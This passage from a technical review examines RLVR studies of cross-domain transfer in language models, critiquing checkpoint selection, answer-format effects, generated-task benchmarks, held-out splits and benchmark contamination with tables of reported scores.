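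Their choice of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, is a bigger concern. They tested each run every 10 steps on 13 tasks from all the domains and kept the checkpoint with the highest average score. They then used the same scores in the matrix, which made lucky results more likely to appear there. Averaging over 13 tasks keeps that bias small, but the method also favours checkpoints saved before any serious loss outside the training domain. Someone training a maths model would normally stop when maths scores peak, and by then the other scores might have fallen.

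Yin and colleagues reported the final version of each model instead, and their intermediate scores show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Their starting model scored 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond. A copy trained on web questions, mostly from science and engineering, scored 53.5% after 5 passes through its training data, a gain of about 10 points, but 38.9% after 15, a loss of 4.5. The maths-trained copy scored 40.4%, 47.5%, 45.0% and finally 43.4%, so its final score matches the starting model's partly because of when training stopped. Much of this variation is probably noise, since the test is small.

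A transfer study can avoid the problem by choosing checkpoints with a separate set of training-domain questions, or by fixing the number of training steps in advance.

### Harder maths problems

Cheng and colleagues also compared two maths runs of 200 steps each. One used the full range of problems and the other used mainly harder ones. The harder problems raised maths scores but had mixed effects elsewhere:

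| Benchmark | All maths problems | Mainly harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

The 9.2-point difference on HumanEval amounts to 15 of 164 problems. It is unlikely to be pure chance, because accuracy on that test collapsed after about 100 steps of training on the harder problems. The table gives the best scores within 200 steps, so the model may have scored even lower by the end of the run.

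However, the comparison is between two trained models, so 73.1% is not necessarily a loss from RLVR. Another team measured the same starting model at 70.1% on HumanEval, though with a different prompt. The harder problems may have reduced a gain rather than caused a loss.

### A new domain or a familiar dataset?

Zebra puzzles provide the most striking evidence that logic needs its own training data. GURU-7B, which Cheng and colleagues trained on the whole collection, scored 39.4% on them. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and SimpleRL-7B, two released models trained on maths from the same starting model, scored 1.0% and 0.6%.

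Those two scores are too low to measure deduction. The scorer gives partial credit, and the GURU generator makes puzzles with 10 to 15 objects and at least five attributes. If the test puzzles are the same sizes and the scorer gives credit per cell, filling the grid at random should score about 7% to 10%. So the maths-trained models probably failed to return a complete, readable grid for most puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter versions did no better, at 0.5% and 1.2%, which also suggests a problem with their output.

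Other benchmarks in the same comparison show how much depends on the choice of test. GURU's training data includes problems from the same source as some of them but not others:

| Benchmark | Same source in GURU's training data? | GURU-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | SimpleRL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | Yes | 39.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CodeI/O (simulation) | Yes | 15.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
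| CRUXEval, inferring inputs (simulation) | No | 61.7 | 69.4 | 56.3 |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs (simulation) | No | 71.3 | 65.9 | 58.3 |
| HiTab (tables) | Yes | 74.2 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | Yes | 44.9 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| FinQA (tables) | No | 34.7 | 37.6 | 35.1 |

GURU-7B led on all four benchmarks whose source it had trained on, but on only one of the other three. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports and tables, it scored slightly below both maths-trained models. The larger GURU-32B did lead on FinQA, but by less than a point, compared with 6 to 8 points on the two parts of CRUXEval.

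In the transfer matrix, the logic, simulation and table tests all come from datasets or generators that also supplied training problems, while HumanEval, MBPP and the science test do not. The large gains from training on logic, simulation or tables may come partly from learning the layout and conventions of one dataset. Testing on table questions from a source absent from training would show how much of the table gain is specific to the dataset.

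### Does pretraining exposure explain the pattern?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains so much maths, code and science that models already have the relevant skills, and that RLVR on almost any domain brings them out. Skills that are rare in pretraining data would have to be learned from problems in the domain itself. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a proper test would measure or vary the amount of each domain in the pretraining data, and they did neither.

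Some of their results fit the simpler explanation that easy tests gain more than hard ones. Contest maths and contest programming are presumably common in pretraining data too, yet AIME and LiveCodeBench gained little from training on other domains. The simulation tasks use Python, which is also common, but CodeI/O gained little too. The starting model's score on CodeI/O was among its lowest.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from repeated sampling. On AIME 2024, GURU-7B lost its advantage over its starting model at 64 attempts per problem, which suggests that the starting model could already solve many of the same problems occasionally. On zebra puzzles, GURU-7B kept its lead, as expected if it had learned something new. But it could also have kept its lead if the starting model rarely produces a readable grid, because extra attempts would then help little. The experiment would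 be more convincing if the starting model had first learned the answer format.

To limit format gains, they trained each model until its scores levelled off, so that it had finished learning to follow the instructions, and used the same system prompt throughout. This makes comparisons between trained copies fairer. But the starting model has had no chance to learn the format, so a trained copy's improvement over it still includes format gains, and training for longer ensures that it includes all of them.

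### Why maths training both helped and hurt code

Researchers disagree most about how maths training affects programming. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on maths, code or logic puzzles. Their two maths datasets were DeepScaleR, which consists largely of competition problems, and CountDown, in which the model has to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

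Training the pretrained model on CountDown cut its average score on two coding tests from 67.5% to 29.6%. They conclude that maths training can impair coding because the two need different kinds of reasoning. Yin and colleagues found the opposite with competition problems from MATH. The scores for each coding test suggest another explanation:

| Starting model | Maths data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
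| **Li and colleagues** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | DeepScaleR | 70.1 → 82.0 | 64.8 → 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | CountDown | 70.1 → 23.8 | 64.8 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepScaleR | 82.9 → 78.1 | 62.8 → 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CountDown | 82.9 → 79.9 | 62.8 → 61.2 |
| **Yin and colleagues** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 58.5 → 82.9 | 44.1 → 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 32.9 → 87.2 | 43.1 → 65.7 |
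| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 54.9 → 56.7 | 51.4 → 56.6 |

After DeepScaleR training, the pretrained Qwen2.5 model gained 12 points on HumanEval but lost 26 on MBPP. The two tests are so alike that a real change in programming skill should move both scores in the same direction. In a run that combined maths with puzzles, HumanEval fell to 25.0% while MBPP was unchanged at 64.8%, so that model could evidently still write Python.

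The largest changes in both directions come from pretrained starting models. The instruction-tuned models moved by less than 5 points on HumanEval and less than 10 on MBPP. This may be because pretrained models have not settled on a way to present an answer, so almost any training can make their output easier or harder for a scorer to read. Qwen3-8B-Base started well below the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on HumanEval, which is hard to explain by a lack of programming knowledge.

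The prompts also differed. Li and colleagues asked for HumanEval answers inside special tags, but for MBPP they showed three solved examples in another layout. Yin and colleagues presented both tests as ordinary chat requests. CountDown training rewards the model for putting a short equation inside the answer tags, and this training may have interfered on HumanEval, where the tags were supposed to hold a program.

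Li and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt template directly. A template is the fixed text around a question, including any instructions about how to answer. They took the pretrained model after training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver works out who is lying, and tested it with three templates:

| Template | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
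| Same as in training | 68.4 | 60.4 | 51.8 | 94.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen's standard template | 69.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 94.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare template | 72.8 | 61.0 | 3.0 | 31.3 | 16.2 |

All three rows show the same model, but its MBPP score ranges from 3.0% to 64.4%. With the training template, puzzle training seems to have lowered its score by 13 points, though the drop almost disappears with Qwen's template.

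Yin and colleagues' coding scores also depend on how answers are scored. When they repaired answers in which Qwen3-8B-Base had written line breaks as literal characters, the model's MBPP score rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Without this repair, the apparent gain from maths training would have been more than twice as large.

The length of training can also change whether transfer appears positive or negative. In a separate one-epoch run, maths training cut Qwen3-4B-Base's HumanEval score from 58.5% to 7.3%. In the main run, the score was 81.1% after five epochs. Yin and colleagues attribute the very low early scores mostly to the model still learning the response format. If they had stopped after one epoch, they could have concluded that maths training severely damages coding ability.

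### Does maths training help with puzzles?

The same problem affects the puzzle results. The pretrained Qwen2.5 model's ZebraLogic score rose from 0.3% to 21.5% after DeepScaleR training and to 31.2% after code training. Li and colleagues conclude that maths and puzzle skills support each other.

These scores are probably percentages of cells filled correctly rather than of whole puzzles solved, because otherwise the instruction-tuned model's 31.5% would match GPT-4o's score. If so, they are close to chance, since random guessing gets between 25% and 29% of ZebraLogic cells right, depending on how one averages over puzzle sizes. The pretrained model may simply have learned to return a complete grid. After maths training, the instruction-tuned model's score fell slightly to 29.7%.

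The knights-and-knaves results are better evidence of transfer. Training on DeepScaleR raised scores from 17.9% to 26.7% for the pretrained model and from 10.1% to 25.0% for the instruction-tuned one. Guessing would solve well under 10% of these puzzles. Transfer also occurred in the other direction, with training on the puzzles raising the instruction-tuned model's MATH-500 score from 69.0% to 73.2%. These gains are modest, but they are inconsistent with a strict rule that logic improves only with logic training.

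### When the losses are real

Some losses outside the training domain probably reflect worse reasoning. Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Warm Up Before You Train*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on sets of up to 100 problems from one domain. Training on 50 Python problems lowered its MATH score by 13.8 points, and training on history questions lowered its MMLU-Pro score by 8.5 points.

The history-trained model had learned to give very short answers, which works for recalling facts but leaves little room for working through a calculation. Cheng and colleagues also found that answers became shorter during training on code, logic and tables, and longer during training on maths and science. If shorter reasoning carries over to other subjects, it could lower scores in ways that better parsing would not fix. A study can check for this by reporting answer lengths on each out-of-domain test.

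Shrestha and colleagues propose a warm-up before RLVR, in which the model imitates long solutions to knights-and-knaves puzzles. After RLVR, the warmed-up models usually scored better outside the training domain. The published comparison uses the original pretrained model as its baseline, so the gains it attributes to RLVR include those from the warm-up.

In one case, the warm-up alone raised the score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, by 15.3 points, but it did not prevent a drop during RLVR on maths. After RLVR, the model scored 1.4 points below the original model and about 17 points below the warmed-up model, which was its true starting point.

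### Transfer with a statistical guarantee

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report a more recent matrix with much larger tests. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on maths, code, general knowledge and SQL, the language for querying databases. Each run lasted 200 steps and used nearly the same recipe, except that the SQL run had a higher learning rate and let the model query the database before answering.

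They then trained a compressed version of each model to reproduce its behaviour. The compressed version changes the starting model through 3,984 numbers, each of which can take one of five values. Such a small change can't store many memorised answers, which let them prove a minimum accuracy on new problems from the training domain. These minimums were 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

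The guarantee for other domains works differently. It requires a sample of questions with known answers from the new domain, and compression plays no part in it. For right-or-wrong scoring, the formula is

guaranteed accuracy = measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of questions, n is the number of answers sampled per question, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 4,096 questions, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 2.4 points. In other words, the guarantee is a cautious reading of an ordinary test score. It does not predict transfer to a domain that nobody has tested.

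The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the starting model's score in 9 of the 12 pairs of different domains. Maths training helped in every other domain, including SQL, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, on general knowledge. But the worst result came from SQL training tested on maths, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the starting model's score. That figure includes a 2.4-point deduction, so the measured loss was only about 1.6 points, and the results give little evidence of serious harm.

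Zhu and colleagues suggest that maths training produces skills that transfer broadly, while other training lacks the precision that maths needs. But the largest gain, in general knowledge after maths training, may partly reflect the answer format. Maths and general-knowledge answers both had to appear in a box, whereas code and SQL answers did not. Training on code and SQL also raised general-knowledge scores, by about 9 to 11 points, so practice with the box can't explain the whole gain. It could still account for some of the extra 15 points or so from maths training.

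Their results also seem to conflict with GURU's. Maths was the hardest domain to improve by training on other domains, whereas in GURU almost any training raised maths scores. The maths test is a likely reason, since its problems go up to International Mathematical Olympiad level, while GURU's gains were largest on easier tests such as MATH-500. The starting model and the compressed training method also differed.

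### Comparing trained copies with each other

A matrix is most informative when researchers compare trained copies within a column, not just each copy with the starting model. If every kind of training teaches a model to finish its answers and present them clearly, comparing the copies with each other largely cancels out that shared benefit.

Yin and colleagues included an unusually useful comparison. They trained one copy on 5,000 chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned maths or statistics. A reward model, trained on human preferences, scored its answers without seeing any correct solutions. The chat-trained copy did nearly as well on maths as the copy trained with RLVR on maths problems:

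| Benchmark | Starting model | Maths training | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 41.3 | 43.6 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |

Maths training beat chat training by only 0.6 points on HumanEval. On AIME, maths training gained 6.6 points, 2.6 more than chat training. Chat training therefore produced nearly all of the coding gain and much of the maths gain.

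Formatting does not seem to explain all the gains, because the chat-trained copy also made fewer reasoning errors on MATH-500 than the starting model (20.0% of problems, compared with 26.6%). The reward model may score sound reasoning higher, as Yin and colleagues suggest, or both kinds of training may bring out the same existing abilities. Learning to finish answers within the length limit probably also contributes. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, the starting model hit that limit on 25.6% of its answers, compared with 3.2% after maths training and 1.4% after chat training.

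Comparing copies does not remove every bias. A maths-trained copy may have been trained on the exact answer format that a science test uses, while a code-trained copy has not. Equal numbers of problems also don't guarantee equal amounts of learning, because in group-based training the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails. Li and colleagues also used unequal training budgets, sampling eight answers per maths problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but five per code or puzzle problem with a limit of 4,096.

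The design also can't separate the effect of a domain from the effect of the dataset that represents it. When Li and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5 model on maths, its average coding score was 60.6% with DeepScaleR and 29.6% with CountDown, a difference of 31 points. With puzzles, the average was 56.1% with knights-and-knaves and 68.0% with a second dataset. Switching from DeepScaleR to knights-and-knaves changed the average by less than 5 points, even though it changed the domain. Training on both maths datasets together gave 64.2%, so the collapse after CountDown training probably reflects that narrow task more than maths. Using at least two datasets per domain would show whether an effect belongs to the domain.

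Repeated runs are also rare. Yin and colleagues trained one configuration, a mixture of maths and chat prompts, with two random seeds. The results differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA-Diamond. Small differences between single runs in these matrices could therefore be due to chance. Nearly all the starting models also come from the Qwen family. The one Llama model gained 1.8 points on HumanEval from maths training, the same as from chat training.

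## Generated tasks whose distance from training is set in advance

Nobody knows how far apart the domains are in a transfer matrix built from public datasets. A LiveCodeBench problem differs from an AIME problem in subject, wording, length, difficulty and answer format, so a low score on one after training on the other has many possible causes.

If a program writes both the training and the test problems, the experimenter can change one property at a time and see where the score drops. ZebraLogic's generator can vary puzzle size, and the experiments in this section also vary the type of function, the type of question or the rules of the problem. However, the tasks are artificial, so success on them may not carry over to anything people need done.

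### Running a function backwards

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model an output and the Python code for a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model had to find several different inputs that produce that output.

In one of their examples, each output digit is the absolute difference between an input digit and the digit to its right, with the last digit paired with the first. Given the output 22, the model has to find three inputs that produce it. If the input digits are a and b, both output digits equal |a − b|, which must be 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct.

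Pang and Wang call this approach *derivation*. The alternative, *enumeration*, is guessing whole strings and checking each one. Guessing works well enough here because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct, but for the output 222222, only 112 of the million six-digit strings are correct.

They wrote 24 functions that can produce the same output from different inputs, trained on 18 and kept 6 for testing. The training tasks had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two answers. Five test sets of 1,024 tasks each covered a range of distances:

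| Test set | Functions | Output length | Answers requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | The 6 unseen functions | 4–6 | 2 |
| More Answers | The 6 unseen functions | 4–6 | 3–6 |
| Longer Outputs | The 6 unseen functions | 6–10 | 2 |
| Longer Outputs & More Answers | The 6 unseen functions | 6–10 | 3–6 |
| Length Change | 6 functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input | 9 in the published example | 3 in the published example |

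After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 91% on the in-distribution set and more than 80% on More Answers, but only 6% on Length Change. It used derivation in 85% of its answers on the in-distribution set but in fewer than half on each of the three hardest sets, where it often guessed strings in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

The in-distribution set is a sound held-out benchmark by the usual standard, because its functions were new to the model. An evaluator who used only that set would have concluded that the model could invert functions in general. More new tasks of the same kind could not have revealed the failure.

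The cause of the failure is unclear because Length Change alters several things at once. Its published example also has a longer output and asks for more answers than the training tasks. All six of its functions use remainders after division by 5, a step that does not appear in Pang and Wang's descriptions of the training functions. Enumeration can't fully explain the failure, because answers that used derivation also scored poorly. The model still used derivation in 48% of its answers on this set, and given the overall score of 6%, those answers earned at most an eighth of the available credit on average.

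### Adding tasks with one solution

Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original tasks and tasks with exactly one correct input. One of the new functions reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. Enumeration rarely succeeds on these tasks, because only one of the million six-digit strings is correct.

The second model also scored about 91% on the in-distribution set. On Length Change, it averaged 21.7% over three training runs, compared with 5.3% for the original recipe, and its share of derivation was 93% instead of 48%. Its lowest score in the three runs (18.3%) was three times the original recipe's highest (6.0%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two models with similar scores on an ordinary held-out test can therefore differ fourfold on a shifted one.

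The improvement is surprising because the one-solution tasks are less like the test tasks than the original training tasks are. Adding more functions with several solutions did not help, so greater variety does not explain the improvement. With three one-solution tasks for every original task, the model used derivation most often but scored lower than it did with the equal mixture. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers.

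All these results come from one starting model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was at the edge of its ability. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached only 27.1% on the in-distribution set after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 97.8% after 20 steps. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is.

### Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, published more than 100 problem generators with automatic checkers, in categories such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four of the categories and tested each copy on some of the others:

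| Tested on | Starting model | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC (grid patterns) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition (other patterns) | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
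| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 16 pairs, and some of the gains were large. Stojanovski and colleagues take this as strong evidence that RLVR develops reasoning skills that transfer between domains.

Much of the trained copies' gain may be a shared benefit of any training, such as clearer answers. Logic and games training gave almost the same score on cognition, and algebra and algorithm training gave almost the same score on arithmetic. The games-trained copy also gained 22 points on algebra, even though it stopped improving early in its own training. Geometry is better evidence of a specific skill, because algorithm training added 22 points there and games training added only 6.

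The table has no scores for copies tested on their own category, so it can't show what fraction of a gain transfers. A separate experiment held out one task in a category and trained on others from it. Gains ranged from 2.0 points in cognition to 11.7 in algebra. In games, the score rose from zero to 3.3%, which Stojanovski and colleagues describe as an entirely new capability. But on sets of 50 problems, 3.3% is only one or two correct answers per run.

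They label the scores in both experiments "Acc@3" without defining it. It could mean the average accuracy over three runs or pass@3, which would make the scores look much higher. The average is more likely, because 5 correct answers out of 150 (three runs of 50 problems) gives a score of 3.3%, while pass@3 on 50 problems can only give multiples of 2%. It is also unclear whether the three runs repeated the training or only the test, and the results do not include the spread between them.

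### Causal graphs and weak starting models

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, controlled two kinds of distance. Each problem describes ten variables that can be 0 or 1, and gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes. The model has to calculate a probability in response to one of three types of question:

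- **Association:** how likely is A, given that we observe B?
- **Intervention:** how likely would A be if we forced B to take a certain value?
- **Counterfactual:** given that we observed C, how likely would A have been if B had been different?

In one intervention question, B is forced to 0, and A also depends on D, being 0 with probability 0.83 when D is 0 and 0.22 when D is 1. D is 0 with probability 0.49, so the probability that A is 0 is 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51, or about 0.52. The second kind of distance is the number of variables that matter to the answer, which determines how many such sums the model has to do.

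Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes on one type of question and tested them on all three. The table shows accuracy on association questions after training on intervention questions:

| Model size | Starting model | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16.9 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| 7 billion | 23.9 | 60.1 | 49.4 |
| 32 billion | 66.5 | 81.9 | 60.7 |

The SFT models learned to give the answer without any working, so this is a weak version of SFT. RLVR beat it at the two larger sizes but not at the smallest.

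After RLVR, the 3-billion-parameter model also skipped necessary sums more often, which its score does not show. In a sample of intervention questions, it skipped them in 36% before RLVR and in 80% after training on that type of question. Its step-by-step calculations had rarely succeeded, so they had seldom earned a reward, and RLVR apparently taught it to guess instead. The 7-billion-parameter model succeeded often enough to learn from its working, and its rate of errors in setting up the calculation fell from 40% to 16%.

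Counterfactual questions were too hard at every size. Lu and colleagues found no sign in the answers they read that any model used the standard method for these questions, and a hint describing the method did not help.

Because they generated the problems, they could also identify questions that a model can get right while ignoring the observation and the intervention. Removing these left only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual questions. The 3-billion model trained on intervention questions scored 37.2% on the full set but 6.3% on the 712. About half of the association questions have the same flaw, so the scores in the table above are also too high. Few public benchmarks allow this kind of check.

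### Training on the test questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much an ordinary held-out split reveals after RLVR. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, and then gave both copies the test. Their *Oracle Performance Gap* is

OPG = (score after training on the test questions − score after training on the training questions) / score after training on the test questions

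If training on the test questions raises the score to 80% and training on the training questions raises it to 60%, the gap is 25%. With RLVR, the gap almost disappeared. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on 10% of the training questions | Trained on all the training questions | Trained on the test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
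| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (contest maths) | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

Gaps were similarly small, between 0.3% and 1.1%, on three other sets of medical, logic and general-knowledge questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions is no longer a sufficient test of generalisation. That is right if generalisation means transfer to other kinds of problem, but a near-zero gap is also partly reassuring. It suggests that the models gained little from memorising individual answers, since memorisation would have made practising the exact test questions more helpful. What they learned applies equally to both halves of the benchmark, and could be better reasoning, the answer format or some habit that suits that dataset. On HeadQA, a tenth of the training questions produced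 90% of the gain, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 3-billion one before training. Both results suggest that format played a large part.

For a transfer study, the lesson is that a held-out split guards against memorisation and little else.

The comparison with SFT is less convincing. Chen and colleagues report gaps of 5% to 36% for SFT and treat them as the normal pattern. But SFT damaged most of these models so badly that even training on the test questions left them scoring below the starting model. On MATH, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 68.8% to 64.2%. On HeadQA, the published scores after SFT on the test questions are identical to the starting scores at both model sizes, which may be a copying error. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with MuSR also showed that SFT does not always produce a gap.

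### Distance in wording and changed rules

Chen and colleagues also measured transfer within maths at five distances. They used a language model to place about 45,000 problems on a map of meaning, where similar texts are close together, and trained on 2,000 problems from one small region. They then sorted the rest by distance from that region into five equal groups and tested 80 problems from each:

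| Change from the starting model | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

They describe the negative values as evidence that narrow training harms performance on distant problems. But a drop of 2.5 points on 80 problems is only two problems. The steady decline across the groups is more persuasive than any single value, although the two models don't confirm it independently because both answered the same 400 problems. Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to similar reasoning, since two questions about trains may need completely different methods.

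In a third test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote maths problems so that each one stated a false rule for the model to follow. Chen and colleagues call these problems counterfactual, though in a different sense from the questions about causal graphs. Normally, to count the divisors of 12 = 2² × 3¹, one adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. One rewritten problem says to add the results instead, so the correct answer is 3 + 2 = 5. The trained model did not follow this instruction and answered 6.

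On the rewritten problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, versus 74.8% on ordinary ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0%, versus 64.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning. Their examples show that this happens, but the test doesn't measure the effect of RLVR, because they published no scores for the starting models. Those models may have ignored the rules as often or more often.

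Some of the drop may also come from flaws in the problems. One problem redefines speed as time divided by distance and gives 1/60 km/h as the official answer for 120 km in 2 hours. The number follows the rule, but the unit should be hours per kilometre. Three reviewers checked 50 problems and judged about 95% solvable, so flaws like this probably account for only a small part of a 34-point drop.

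A model can't pass a test with changed rules by recalling a familiar solution, so such a test could still be a good measure of transfer if researchers also run it on the starting model.

### Does success on generated tasks predict anything else?

The evidence that gains on generated tasks carry over to ordinary benchmarks is weak. Pang and Wang tested their models on six sets of maths problems. The average score rose from 35.1% for the starting model to 35.9% with the original recipe and 39.8% with the one-solution tasks added. The three models rank in the same order on Length Change, but nearly 90% of the gain from adding the one-solution tasks comes from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have about 100 questions in total. The gain on these three sets amounts to nine more correct answers. On MATH-500, the largest difference between any two of the three models was 1.4 points.

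Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1 points and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7, from 48.5% to 58.2%. However, Chen and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 62.2% on MATH without this training. The two teams may have used different prompts and subsets of the questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a change of prompt alone might produce much of Qwen's apparent gain.

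None of these experiments tested anything close to professional work. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators struggle with tasks that need extensive knowledge, creativity or unstructured answers, which describes most of what a lawyer or an analyst does. A generator also controls only the distance from the RLVR data. Qwen's pretraining data may include many zebra puzzles and few questions about causal graphs, in which case two shifts that look equal on paper could be very different for the model. (Generated problems can also help detect memorised benchmark answers, which is the purpose of the arithmetic set RandomCalculation.)

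Failures on generated tasks are therefore more informative than successes. If a model fails when a familiar puzzle gets longer, the claim that it has learned to reason in general is hard to defend. Solving the longer puzzle is weaker evidence for that claim, because a task such as reading a contract differs from the training problems in wording, required knowledge and the standard for a good answer as well as in length.

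## Studies of contamination and what it does to a transfer result

Researchers can generate new puzzles on demand, but most transfer studies also use public benchmarks, whose questions and answers have often been online for years. Contamination can raise the scores of both the starting model and the trained model, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't generally remove its effect. RLVR can change how many memorised answers a model produces, and a question that the starting model already answers from memory can't show an improvement in reasoning.

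### Why contamination does not cancel

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions leaked into the pretraining data. The model recalls the answers to some of the leaked questions and solves a fixed share of all the remaining questions by reasoning.

| | Recalled | Solved by reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False transfer** | | | |
| Starting model | 10 | 40% of 90 = 36 | 46 |
| Trained model | 30 | 40% of 70 = 28 | 58 |
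| **Hidden transfer** | | | |
| Starting model | 50 | 40% of 50 = 20 | 70 |
| Trained model | 50 | 50% of 50 = 25 | 75 |
| Trained model that also forgets 10 answers | 40 | 50% of 60 = 30 | 70 |

In the first case, the score rises by 12 points although the model reasons no better. In the second, the model's reasoning improves by 10 points, but the score rises by only 5, and it doesn't rise at all if the model also forgets ten answers.

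Both effects have some experimental support. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens, once with clean text and once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions deliberately added near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same SFT or RLVR on clean data, and the contaminated models scored higher, in nearly every case by more than 2 points and at most by about 4. Post-training had brought back the effect of the leak, and someone who measured only the contaminated models would have credited those points to the training.

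The effect is small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the difference between two models has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and each model was trained only once. The evidence for the effect is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

After RLVR, the contaminated models also led slightly on two benchmarks that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that RLVR turned the leaked material into a more general skill. However, GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so memorizing the originals could directly raise scores on it, though this is a less plausible explanation for the lead on HumanEval.

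The best illustration of hidden transfer comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They gave two models SFT on worked solutions, either clean or with half the questions from six benchmarks mixed in, and then RLVR on clean problems. The benchmarks were GPQA and five maths sets. They did not present their results as a test of transfer, but subtracting their average scores gives one:

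| Starting model | SFT data | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Clean | 38.4 | 40.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | With benchmark questions | 47.2 | 45.6 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Clean | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | With benchmark questions | 40.7 | 41.7 | +1.0 |

For Qwen, the same kind of training seems to help when the starting model is clean and hurt when it is contaminated. But the differences are small for benchmarks of this size, and on GPQA alone the two model families' scores moved in opposite directions.

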